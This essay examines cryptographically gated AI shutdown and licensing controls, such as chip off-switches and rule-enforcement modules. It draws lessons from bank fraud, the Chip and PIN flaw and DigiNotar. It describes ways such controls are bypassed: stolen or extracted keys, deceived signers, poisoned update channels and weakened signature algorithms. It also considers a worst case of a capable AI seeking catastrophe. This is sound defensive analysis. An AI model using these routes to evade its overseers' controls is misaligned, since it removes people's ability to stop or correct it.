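# Where AI shutdown and control mechanisms fail when the cryptography holds

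## What is a cryptographically gated AI control, and what does sound cryptography guarantee?

A cryptographically gated control lets an AI system, a chip or a command run only with a valid cryptographic authorisation. This is usually a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret signing key can compute for a given message and that anyone can check. The authoriser is the person or body that controls the key and decides what may run. Researchers have proposed such controls mostly for the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. A government might want exported chips to stop working if someone smuggles them onward, or a group of countries might agree that a large cluster should run only while all of them consent. Other proposals put the gate between an AI model and the machinery it steers, so that a command reaches a brake or a valve only if it passes a check that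 the model cannot alter.

A cryptographically gated control is attractive because it does not depend on the AI behaving well or on people being cleverer than the AI. A model that can outwit its overseers in conversation still cannot guess a 256-bit number. But banks, card networks and software companies have relied on the same mathematics for decades, and some of their costliest failures happened without anyone breaking it.

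### Keys, signatures and certificates

Public-key cryptography uses a pair of numbers generated together, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. To sign a message, the holder of the private key first runs it through a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash. A second calculation combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check that they match. Producing a matching signature without the private key should require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. In the RSA scheme, that problem is closely tied to factoring a very large number into primes, and in ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, it concerns points on a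 curve.

A signature stays valid if somebody records it and presents it again later. The usual defence is a nonce, a number used only once. The party that wants a fresh answer generates a random number, sends it out, and accepts only a signature that covers that number. It rejects a recorded signature because that signature covers an earlier nonce.

Anyone using a public key also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named website or party, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes how browsers check a site's certificate. They follow a chain of signatures from that certificate, through the authority that signed it, up to a trusted root certificate that ships with the browser. Keys higher in the chain give their holders more power. A thief with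 a website's key can impersonate that website, while a thief with an intermediate authority's key can sign certificates for any site (Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*).

Organisations with valuable keys keep them in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs on request without releasing them. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers, does a similar job on a smaller scale. These devices make a key very hard to copy but do much less to prevent its misuse, because they will sign for anyone who can make a request.

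### An off-switch inside the chip

The most concrete published design for a gated AI chip is in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block works independently and controls a small part of the chip's ordinary circuitry.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the piece of machinery it controls does not work.
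2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which travels to the authoriser, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid for that nonce alone and sends it back. A licence, here and in similar proposals, is a signed message that permits a chip or model to run for a limited time or amount of work.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. A valid licence raises the allowance by a set amount.
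5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the machinery halts until another licence arrives.

The machinery can be as simple as Petrie's minimal example, a switch that sends data left or right according to the first bit of an address. The chip depends on these switches, so if a few stop working, the whole computation comes out wrong. Someone who wanted to use a stolen chip would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks, one by one, without damaging the logic packed around them. Petrie's design is meant to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

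Ten thousand blocks would take up around 0.5% of a die the size of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. A compact ECDSA circuit needs roughly 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, plus some for the rest of the block, Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors per block, or 400 million for all ten thousand.

Repeated nonces are no real worry either. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one with an existing licence at about $10^{-25}$, after 36 trillion licences. (The working in the paper, with a thousand blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day for five years, gives nearer 3.7 trillion. The larger figure fits ten thousand blocks per chip. The chance is negligible in both cases.)

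Because the chip holds only a public key, it contains no secret worth extracting, and the messages can pass through untrusted hands. A smuggler could carry the nonces and licences back and forth on a laptop and gain nothing by it. The authoriser holds the only secret and decides whether to issue a licence. Petrie does not cover how the authoriser should decide, but mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as candidates for the role.

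### Dead-man's switch or stop command

Petrie's block is a dead-man's switch, which stops the system unless permission is regularly renewed. The more familiar off-switch is a stop command, where the system runs until it receives and carries out an order to stop. Petrie chose the dead-man's switch because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips whose location is unknown and which may be shielded or disconnected from the internet.

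The choice also determines whether unforgeable signatures can enforce a halt. If the authoriser signs its stop commands, the signature prevents a prankster or rival from shutting the chips down with a fake order, but it doesn't prevent an owner who wants to keep them running from blocking or ignoring the genuine order. Under a dead-man's switch, the chips stop unless they receive a fresh valid licence, which is computationally infeasible for the owner to forge without the key.

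The drawback is that any ordinary breakdown, such as a cut network cable, a flaw in the blocks or a flood that closes an authoriser's office, would also idle chips doing legitimate work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore contact or carry the messages by another route. Longer licences keep chips running through longer outages, but they also let an unwanted run continue for longer.

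### The argument from exhaustive key search

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, make the boldest claim about how much protection cryptography gives against an adversary far more intelligent than any human. In their framework, an AI controls a critical system, a car in the worked example, but its commands go first to a rule enforcement module on a separate device. The module checks each command against a set of rules and passes on a compliant version, which may be no command at all. Digital signatures protect both the rules and the module's code, and only the module can send commands to the steering and brakes.

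Wang and colleagues then assume a worst case in which the AI aims to cause a catastrophe, has the full source code and design of everything around it, and can find every vulnerability. They argue that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break the cryptography only by exhaustive key search, which means trying every possible key. A 256-bit key has $2^{256}$ possible values. If each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core, 3 GHz processor, and each core tried one key per clock cycle, the expected search time would be about $6 \times 10^{47}$ years.

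The arithmetic is right, but the claim as stated is too strong, as the standard tables show. Garrett notes that NIST, the US standards institute, rates signature schemes in "bits of security", where a rating of $n$ bits means that the best known attack takes about $2^n$ steps. P-256, the most common curve for ECDSA, uses 256-bit keys and rates 128 bits. RSA needs a 3,072-bit key to reach the same rating. The ratings are lower than the key lengths because mathematicians have already found shortcuts. An attack with $2^{128}$ steps is still infeasible, so those shortcuts don't matter in practice. But an infinitely intelligent AI would by definition know every shortcut that exists, and nobody has proved that there are no more. Wang and colleagues do attach the condition that the underlying mathematical assumptions remain valid, but this makes the claim circular, because it assumes that no attack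 is better than key search.

They attach other conditions too, and these do most of the work.

- The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
- The signing keys do not leak.
- Attacks on hardware are out of scope. Software that attacks hardware components is in scope; an AI that uses a robot to resolder a circuit is not.
- Humans can write a set of rules that, if fully enforced, would keep the critical system from threatening society. The rules need only cover present and foreseeable risks, since people can sign new ones later.

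The condition about keys depends on the condition about hardware. Wang and colleagues treat key leakage as impossible because the key never leaves a cryptographic chip that the adversary cannot physically touch. Petrie's main adversary is a well-funded group that has the chips in its own workshop. So the guarantee in *Governable AI* does not extend to a chip in a smuggler's possession, even if both designs use the same signature algorithm.

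Wang and colleagues also supply a formal proof. One premise is that when the enforcement module loads, the platform compares the loaded code with a signature made over the genuine module. A parallel premise covers the rules, where the signature is over a rule set already assumed to be adequate. From these premises, the proof shows that what runs is what somebody signed, but it assumes from the start that they signed the right thing. This is a respectable result about tampering, and Wang and colleagues say openly that they leave the quality of the rules aside. Even so, "provable safety" in the paper's subtitle implies much more than the proof shows.

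### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone able to use the signing key signed the hash of these bytes. In the signing procedure that Wang and colleagues describe, an official plugs a USB key into an offline terminal, the terminal computes the hash of the new rules, and the cryptographic chip signs that hash. The chip never receives the rules themselves, so it would sign the hash of any other file in the same way.

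A valid signature on a licence for one of Petrie's chips does not show that the official who approved it understood the request, was entitled to sign, could have refused, or made the right decision. She may have thought the request came from a hospital when it came from a front company. She may have changed jobs last month and kept her access. Someone may have threatened her, or her own government may have ordered her to sign. Or she may have been well informed, properly appointed and free to refuse, but still have made a bad decision. In all of these cases the signature is equally valid and the allowance goes up by the same amount.

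The weak points of a gated control lie in that gap. Because the chip accepts a signature from anyone who can use the key, security depends heavily on key custody, which covers how signing keys are created, stored, used, backed up and destroyed. Petrie counts theft of the key as a complete bypass of the off-switch, and destruction of every copy as a permanent shutdown. He recommends a quorum, as do Wang and colleagues. This is a rule that a set number of key holders, such as three of five, must act together. A quorum makes a lone thief's job harder, but it helps less if all the signers are looking at the same misleading screen.

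The control also depends on the support staff who reset signers' passwords, replace their lost tokens and enrol their successors. An adversary can use social engineering against these staff, deceiving or pressuring them into granting access or approval. The hardware that performs the check may also be in a building the adversary owns.

The control also changes over time. The module in *Governable AI* accepts new rules if they carry a valid signature, and the platform accepts a new module in the same way. Anyone who can insert a bad version into the update channel (the route that software or firmware takes from its builders, through signing and delivery, to the machine) can therefore make changes that the control will accept as valid. An authoriser may also revoke an authorisation or certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires. Revocation has the same difficulty as stop commands,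 because it takes effect only if the device receives the notice and acts on it.

### What exists today

Some of this machinery is already in ordinary use for security and sales, with no AI regulator involved. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites two deployed technologies related to AI chip licensing. Secure Boot, common on personal computers, checks the signature on a machine's firmware before letting it start. Intel On Demand sells customers licences that unlock functions in Intel's chips.

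Licensing for AI chips was still a proposal when O'Gara and colleagues surveyed it, and they called the research "nascent". In the version they describe, a licence states an amount of computational work, a meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. It guards against reuse of a licence with a device number and a rising licence number, while Petrie's main design uses a nonce. Petrie's embedded off-switch is also only a proposal. It needs new chips, which he acknowledges would take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace those already installed. He had earlier proposed a firmware version that would use security hardware already on chips. It would be quicker to deploy but easier for a skilled attacker to defeat at a single point.

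Location verification, another proposal in the same survey, relies on attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity or the software it is running. Servers in known places send the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. The scheme requires a private key inside every chip. An owner who extracted the key could install it in another device and have that device answer from wherever the chip was supposed to be.

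*Governable AI* describes a small laboratory prototype. In its experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a modest OpenAI model, planned routes across grid maps, with ten random maps of each size and ten attempts at each map. Alone, the model succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 and 10% on 7×7. When the enforcement module rejected illegal moves and let the model try again, it succeeded every time. In other tests, a Linux system refused to load a module or rule file after tampering, and blocked an unauthorised program from reaching the actuators. These are sensible checks of the basic mechanisms, but nobody tried to mislead a signer, so the experiments don't test the gap described above.

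Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, built a prototype on a different principle. An AI agent must express each action as a set of logical constraints, which a solver checks against fixed safety rules before the agent can act. No attack succeeded in their test scenarios. As is usual for such guarantees, theirs assumes that the trusted core of the system is intact and does not cover physical compromise.

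### The cryptographic results of 2026

The discussion so far assumes that nobody can forge a signature. During 2026, researchers used AI systems to test that assumption, and it is now weaker than it was when the year began.

The early results affected nothing in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a better attack on a cut-down version of the AES cipher. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), HAWK was still a candidate in NIST's standards process, and recovering a key took under four hours on a 96-core server, but only for a small "challenge" version of the scheme. In August, Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic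 constructions. Each failure lay one level above the mathematical assumption meant to support the construction. In one, a signature hash gave two different readable messages the same value, so a signature on one would also be valid for the other. These failures suggest that even within cryptography, the underlying hard problem is often sounder than the constructions built on it.

Attacking a deployed signature scheme became feasible in November. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the resources needed to forge signatures under 1,024-bit RSA. That is a legacy key size, and keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

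On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. As Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and the accompanying guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA) did not say that any algorithm was broken. It did urge a much faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines as algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm and says that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected.

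Outsiders have been trying to work out which algorithms are meant. The NSA gave organisations a list of schemes to look for, which includes EdDSA and every elliptic curve smaller than P-384, but not RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA and would have led to much the same list without any new attack.

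Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) then announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. By Hurst's count, about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from such an authority, so the change is hard to explain as routine maintenance. Garrett observes that Chrome will still trust authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys, which the standard tables rate as weaker than P-256, and takes this as a sign that P-256 is now the weaker of the two. Nobody outside Google has been able to say how much weaker it might be.

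So deployed signature schemes are affected, certainly 1,024-bit RSA and very probably ECDSA on P-256, though the resources needed to attack ECDSA remain secret. This is awkward for both main designs. Petrie's main security block uses ECDSA, and although he does not name a curve, the transistor count depends on a compact elliptic-curve circuit. Wang and colleagues cite Ed25519 (a form of EdDSA), 3,072-bit RSA and ECDSA as examples of algorithms with well-established security, but Ed25519 and ECDSA both belong to the elliptic-curve family now under suspicion. A software company can replace its algorithm at some expense, but an algorithm and public key built into a chip's circuits cannot be changed without replacing the chip.

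Petrie anticipated this and recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would resist quantum attack, some would use symmetric ciphers (where both sides share a secret key), and some would use no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits that the authoriser reveals a few at a time. In 2025 this looked like an extra precaution, but it now looks like a requirement. It also agrees with Otto (2026), who concluded from the week's news in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them.

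Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported on four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November about the lattice mathematics behind the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are the main post-quantum standards for key exchange and signatures. One paper describes a new attack that would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice systems. Anthropic nonetheless said that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted by Matishak and Martin). It is still reasonable to assume that signatures cannot be forged for a control that uses ML-DSA and can change algorithms later, but no longer for one with P-256 fixed in silicon.

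An attacker may not start with the algorithm, even if it has been weakened. Garrett has long advised companies to keep device keys in TPMs, but most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. He guesses that physically extracting a key from such a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, he reasons, keeping a weak key in hardware is still safer than storing a strong one on a disk.

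## How did banks lose money when their ciphers held?

Cash machines were the first large commercial use of cryptography, so they offer the longest record of how thieves steal without breaking the cipher. For years the banks kept most of that record secret. When British customers complained of "phantom withdrawals", debits for cash they said they had never taken out, the banks generally replied that their systems could not be at fault. They said the customer must be lying or mistaken, or a friend or relative must have used the card.

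In 1992 hundreds of these customers sued their banks in the High Court in London. Their lawyers hired Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, to find out how cash machines failed in practice. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements, searched the literature, and drew on his earlier work designing cryptographic equipment for banks. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports his findings, except for some material he withheld for legal reasons.

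In the best-known result, from the version Anderson published in *Communications of the ACM* (1994), only two of hundreds of documented failures of cash-machine security involved technically skilled attacks. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians reprogrammed a communications processor to approve every withdrawal at a machine where their accomplices were waiting. As Anderson describes them, neither attack required codebreaking.

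### Where the money went

Bank staff were one of the main causes. British banks dismissed about 1% of their employees each year for disciplinary reasons, often for petty theft. In Anderson's clearest case, a clerk issued an extra card on the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank's posted statements omitted any item already shown on a statement printed at a cash machine, so the clerk could hide the thefts from her by printing statements himself. When she eventually complained, the bank didn't believe her. It found the thief only because he felt guilty and confessed.

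Another cause was plain error. In 1985 a court convicted a teenage girl in Ashton of stealing £40 from her father. She had pleaded guilty because her lawyers told her she had no defence, but the bank had made a clerical mistake and nothing had been stolen. Before the High Court case, the minister responsible for banking put the error rate at no more than two in three million transactions. Under pressure from the litigation, the official figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000. Britain had about a billion cash-machine transactions a year, so the last official figure implies about 30,000 wrong debits annually, and Anderson's implies 100,000.

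Thieves also stole cards from the post, and these thefts accounted for an estimated 30% of all British payment card losses. When Anderson asked for a higher card limit, his bank posted him two cards and PINs, which arrived only a few days after intruders had torn through his building's mail. The bank had no way to send a card by registered post or to a branch for collection.

Banks also mishandled PINs and keys. A programming error at one small institution gave every customer the same PIN. No one noticed for a long time because the rules for handling PIN letters were so strict that no employee ever saw any but his own.

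At another bank, the master keys for an early hardware security module were stored on memory chips that were supposed to stay under dual control, so that nobody could get at them alone. The staff had changed since the chips were last needed. None of the current staff knew the procedure, and they handed the whole set to a visiting maintenance engineer. He could have forged cards, or shut down all the bank's cash machines by taking the chips.

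Banks could also abandon dual control deliberately. One bank had kept losses low by requiring two people to handle unissued cards and PINs, until a senior manager's protégé abolished the rule to cut costs. Losses rose tenfold. Managers in the affected departments knew, but were unwilling to risk their careers by objecting.

### The wrong threat model

Anderson thought the designers had started from the wrong threat model, that is, the wrong account of who was likely to attack the system and how. The banks had brought in their cryptographers from government in the 1970s, and the cryptographers still expected the military's opponent, a signals agency with money, patience and mathematicians. They concentrated on "what could possibly happen rather than on what was likely to happen". The designers also assumed that the banks buying their equipment knew how to use it. For instance, many security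 modules sent a warning when somebody seemed to be experimenting with the keys, but few banks had written the software to pass that warning to a person.

Banks kept making the mistake because they kept their failures secret. They had no equivalent of an airliner crash inquiry, in which the carrier, the manufacturer and the pilots' union all take part and the findings reach flying instructors. A dismissed technician in New York stole over $80,000 using account numbers printed on discarded receipts. Years later two men in England used the same method, and the bank that suffered most kept printing the full number until mid-1992, when Anderson reproduced the fraud on television.

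At a Cambridge workshop in April 1993, a senior NSA scientist heard him present some of the results and said that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation. This is a single remark, reported by the person whose argument it supported, but it carries some weight because the NSA had seen far more failures than any bank.

### What the survey could miss

It is easy to read too much into the count of two in hundreds, because the cases came largely from disputes, which began when someone noticed a loss and complained. A thief who copied a bank's PIN key and took modest sums from many accounts would have produced the same complaints as cards going astray in the post. The banks would have turned those customers away too, and without a central record of complaints, no one would have seen the pattern.

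The 1993 paper describes a skilled compromise that the bank never noticed. Senior managers and auditors met to create an important key on a laptop lent by a contractor, who recorded the key and later used it to recover the bank's PIN key. He said he did it for fun and stole nothing. We know about the case because he talked about it, and there is no way to estimate how many similar compromises were never disclosed.

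The total number of skilled attacks also depends on what counts as skilled. A maintenance engineer in Scotland fitted a cash machine with a small computer that recorded customers' PINs, then made counterfeit cards. The 1994 article counts as skilled only attacks like codebreaking and tampering with messages between the machine and the bank. A looser definition would add a few more cases, including this one. Some of the ciphers were also weak. One network of more than 40 banks disguised its PINs for five years with a method that a schoolchild could undo. Anderson mentions no theft through that weakness, perhaps because there were easier ways to steal.

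I would expect a hidden wave of codebreaking in the 1980s to have left some trace, because bank accounts have to balance and customers read their statements, which makes a very large theft hard to hide for long. Woods and Li, in their Edinburgh lectures on *Security Engineering*, know of no case in which thieves created money in a bank's ledger, as opposed to impersonating its customers.

### Chip and PIN: valid codes, different records

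Anderson's banks mostly failed around the edges of the cryptography. In 2010 he and three Cambridge colleagues described a failure at its centre. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) concerns EMV, the standard behind most smart-card payments, with over 730 million cards in circulation by early 2008. A purchase has three stages:

1. The card proves to the shop's terminal that it is genuine.
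2. The customer types a PIN. The card compares it with the stored one and tells the terminal whether they match.
3. The card computes an authentication code over the details of the purchase, using a key it shares with the bank that issued it. The bank checks the code and approves or refuses.

The flaw lay between the second stage and the third. The card's answer about the PIN had no cryptographic protection, and the protected message to the bank lacked a clear record of how the shop had verified the customer. A thief with a stolen card could interfere with its exchange with the terminal so that the terminal recorded a correct PIN, while the bank received a message consistent with a sale where no PIN was requested, such as one verified by signature. The thief could then get the bank's real approval with a genuine card and a valid code, without knowing the PIN.

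The team tested cards from most major British banks and found them all vulnerable, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement (2010). Receipts from the fraudulent purchases carried the words "Verified by PIN".

Two researchers seem to have noticed the flaw in 1999, when they considered EMV for internet payments and pointed out that nobody could establish whether the PIN check had taken place. Murdoch's own paper cites them, although he told The Register (2010) that the flaw had existed for over ten years without anybody spotting it, unless criminals had found it and kept quiet. The warning was easy to overlook because the core specification ran to 707 pages, with another 2,126 on testing, and no single section contained enough to understand the whole protocol.

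The researchers had warned the industry in December 2009, two months before going public. The UK Cards Association, the banks' trade body, replied that the method "will never present a real threat to our customers' cards" (*Just how sophisticated will card fraud techniques become?*, Bentham's Gaze, 2015). Its spokeswoman told Out-Law News that the attack was feasible but that thieves had easier options, and that banks could check afterwards whether someone had used the right PIN (*PIN hack could leave cardholders exposed to losses*). Murdoch and colleagues had asked for the records needed for such checks while helping fraud victims, and the banks had always refused.

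The trade body was right that the attack took skill, but its inference that no criminal would have that skill proved wrong about a year later. In May 2011 French bankers noticed that criminals in Belgium were using cards stolen in France. Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues examined the forgeries for the criminal investigation and found that the gang had fitted the necessary electronics inside the card (*When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, 2015). Ferradi's slides on the case list 40 modified cards, 7,000 transactions and a loss of just under €600,000.

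This case also complicates Anderson's argument for openness, because publication may have helped the thieves as well as the banks. Ferradi concludes that such attackers follow academic publications. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't prove that this gang learned the method from the Cambridge paper. SecurityWeek reported in *Fraudsters Stole $680,000 Via MitM Attack on EMV Cards* that by 2015 the forensic team believed a newer card authentication mode and checks in the payment network had closed off the attack.

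### Who paid for the fraud

In 1980 a New York court believed a customer, Dorothy Judd, over Citibank's experts when she denied making several withdrawals. The Federal Reserve then required American banks to refund disputed electronic transactions unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British bankers predicted an avalanche of false claims if they had to do the same. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) found that false claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year.

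In Britain, customers who complained could be prosecuted. One police constable came home from holiday, found six withdrawals he didn't recognise, and told his bank, which had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The bank's technical witness had written the system twenty years earlier and still ran it. The bank had investigated none of the 150 to 200 other disputed transactions. The court convicted the constable anyway, and an appeal was under way when Anderson wrote.

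Anderson and Moore report in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that British banks, which did not carry the losses from fraud, spent more on security than banks that did, and suffered more fraud. They attribute this to moral hazard, the carelessness that sets in when somebody else bears the cost. Staff knew that managers would dismiss complaints, so they grew lazy, and some stole.

British banks also bought hardware security modules to protect PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software. Anderson concluded that the modules served mainly as evidence of diligence that a bank could present in court. American banks had to pay the customer regardless of what equipment they owned, so they had less use for the modules and more for cameras over cash machines, which could show who had taken the money.

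The moral hazard explanation is plausible but unproven, since the two countries differ in many other ways. British banks could also reduce fraud losses without an American refund rule. Levi and Handley (2002) put British losses from all plastic card fraud at around £165 million a year at the start of the 1990s and just over £83 million in 1995, after a report commissioned by the Home Office prompted countermeasures.

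Under Chip and PIN, liability depended on the cryptographic record. The merchant paid for a disputed purchase approved by signature, but the customer paid if the record showed a PIN. The flaw corrupted the part of the record that determined who lost the money. Repairs were slow partly because the bank that issues a card and the bank that serves the shop are usually different companies, and only the issuer had much reason to act. By December 2010 the attack had stopped working on Barclays cards at shops that Barclays also served, according to *A Merry Christmas to all Bankers* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2010), a post on the Cambridge security group's blog. One would expect a fix there first, since Barclays controlled both ends. The same post reports that the banks' trade association had asked the university to take a student's thesis on the flaw offline.

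### How far the banking analogy goes

The case of the maintenance engineer with the master keys is probably the closest parallel to an AI shutdown. The bank's rules required dual control, but the bank needed the procedure so rarely that the people who understood it had left. An authoriser might also go years without refusing a licence or recovering a key from backup, and two-person rules look wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong.

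The chip-and-PIN failure can also occur in AI chip controls. In Petrie's off-switch, a licence covers a random number from the chip, which contains nothing about the computation the chip will run. The authoriser may have a file describing medical research while the chip has only a larger allowance. Both records are accurate and the signature is valid, but they don't establish that the chip is doing the approved work. A designer would have to bind that fact into the signed message or verify it some other way.

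AI developers may have worse incentives than banks. A developer loses money every hour its chips stand idle, while the public bears much of the harm if a dangerous system keeps running. Making the developer liable, as a refund rule does for a bank, would help with losses it can afford to pay but would do little to deter harms that would cost more than the company is worth.

Other parts of the analogy fail. A bank with a billion transactions a year can measure its error rate, tolerate one error in 34,000, and refund the customers who complain. Some losses are harder to absorb or refund, such as the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank and payments that fraudsters talk customers into making, but most card losses are small and many are reversible. An AI shutdown may be needed only once, so its operators would have no error rate to learn from and might be unable to reverse the damage if it failed.

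Bank customers also read their statements and complained about missing money, which produced Anderson's evidence. Nobody loses money from an account when a chip runs on a licence that its authoriser should have refused, so there would be no such complaints. Somebody would have to look for wrongly issued licences, for example by comparing the licences issued with the work that each chip actually did.

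AI controls also face different adversaries than banks did. Anderson described most criminals as unskilled, short of capital and reliant on their victims' mistakes. A government or a capable AI model could exploit the same mistakes and also attempt the technical attacks that card thieves ignored. The ratio of two in hundreds is therefore weak evidence of how an AI control would fail. Anderson also warned that threats can change abruptly. In many countries, organised crime had ignored cash machines for years, and losses jumped once it took an interest.

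He also distinguished secure systems, which must do *at most* what their owner permits, from safety-critical systems, which must do *at least* what people depend on them for. This distinction matters more for a shutdown than for a cash machine. A cash machine that wrongly refuses a withdrawal annoys a customer, but an AI control has to prevent unauthorised running, stop the system when ordered, and let a hospital's legitimate work continue through a network fault.

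Anderson recommended that designers of secure systems copy safety engineers, who list every known way the equipment can fail, explain what will prevent or contain each failure, and test whether people with ordinary training can operate it. In 1993 he knew of nobody who had completed even the list for a commercial cryptographic system. An authoriser could at least run the test by having the staff on duty stop a working cluster while the usual expert is away and one key holder is unreachable.

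## What happens when the holder of a signing key fails?

When one of Anderson's banks mishandled a key, most of the damage stayed with its own customers. A signing key that other people's machines trust, as a key for AI licences would be, can do wider harm because those machines act on any message signed with it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI agent should spend a special currency to decide whether it keeps running. The result is issued as a signed compute licence. The paper accepts that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. Someone who stole the key could issue licences without consulting anybody.

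Investigators have published detailed accounts of two companies that lost control of widely trusted keys: DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011, and Microsoft in 2023.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. By 2011, browsers worldwide trusted its certificates, and the Dutch government used them for its own services. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module in a locked room, on a part of its network that outsiders could not reach directly.

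According to Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the investigation for the Dutch interior ministry, an intruder entered the company's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the certificate servers on 1 July. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July and the last known one on 20 July. Fox-IT counted 531, in names including Google, Facebook, Skype and the CIA. The true total may be higher, because investigators could recognise a false certificate only by its implausible name, and one made out to an ordinary Dutch firm would have looked legitimate.

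The intruder could sign with a key without removing it from the security module. DigiNotar's staff activated each key with a smartcard, and several keys stayed active because the servers used them to sign updated lists of revoked certificates automatically. Anyone who controlled those servers could have the module sign other things. DigiNotar had almost no records of when the cards were in use. Fox-IT could rule out misuse at only one of DigiNotar's certificate authorities, whose card had reportedly been in a vault throughout.

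DigiNotar discovered false certificates on 19 July, after staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with office records. It revoked the ones it found, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the break-in. But it had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's sites and whose serial number survived only in a deleted database file.

From 4 August, somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google on a large scale, almost entirely to people in Iran. Many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still good before accepting it. DigiNotar's server received such queries about the Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses and returned "good" 654,313 times. The number of people affected is uncertain because several can share an address and some older browsers never made the check. The attackers could probably read the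 victims' email and collect their passwords.

For more than three weeks, DigiNotar's own server received evidence of the attack: queries about a serial number that appeared nowhere in its records. The server answered "good" because, under the usual practice, it rejected only revoked certificates. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum a warning that the Chrome browser had displayed. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own certificates that it did not apply to other sites' certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder made it.

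Fox-IT then had to decide which of DigiNotar's other certificates people could still trust. The certificate servers kept their logs on the same machines the intruder controlled, and the intruder had altered records, so a log without suspicious entries was not evidence that no rogue certificates had been issued. The software may also have been able to make near-copies of genuine certificates, with the same serial numbers and dates. Almost every certificate DigiNotar had ever issued from those servers was therefore suspect.

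On 1 September DigiNotar changed its server to treat any certificate missing from its records as revoked rather than valid. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted it followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, but its government certificates and those for legally binding signatures stayed in force until 28 September, and most of the rest until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept using its DigiNotar certificates for longer, with extra precautions. Browser makers could drop DigiNotar in days, but organisations that depended on its certificates needed weeks or months to replace them.

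### Microsoft's stolen key, 2023

The second case comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government body that investigated major security incidents. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that the review links to the Chinese government, had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign tokens, which are digital passes showing that a user has already logged in. With the key, the group could make its own tokens.

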